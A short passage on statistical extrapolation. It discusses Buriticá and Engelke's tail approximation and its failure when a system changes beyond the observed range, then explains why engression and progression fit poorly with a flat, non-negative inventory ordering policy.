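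Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of their approximation to the median shrinks as the fit moves further into the tail, over a range that extends well beyond the data. The absolute error may still be large, because 5% of a very large outcome can be a lot. The assumption can fail if the system changes beyond the observed range. For example, river flow may follow rainfall smoothly until a dam overflows, and no transformation of earlier data would reveal that change.

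Engression and progression don't suit an inventory policy that should order nothing at high stock. Engression needs the function to be strictly monotone near the edge of the data, but this policy is flat at high stock. Progression assumes outcomes with unlimited tails, but orders can't fall below zero. A monotonicity constraint is more useful for such a policy.
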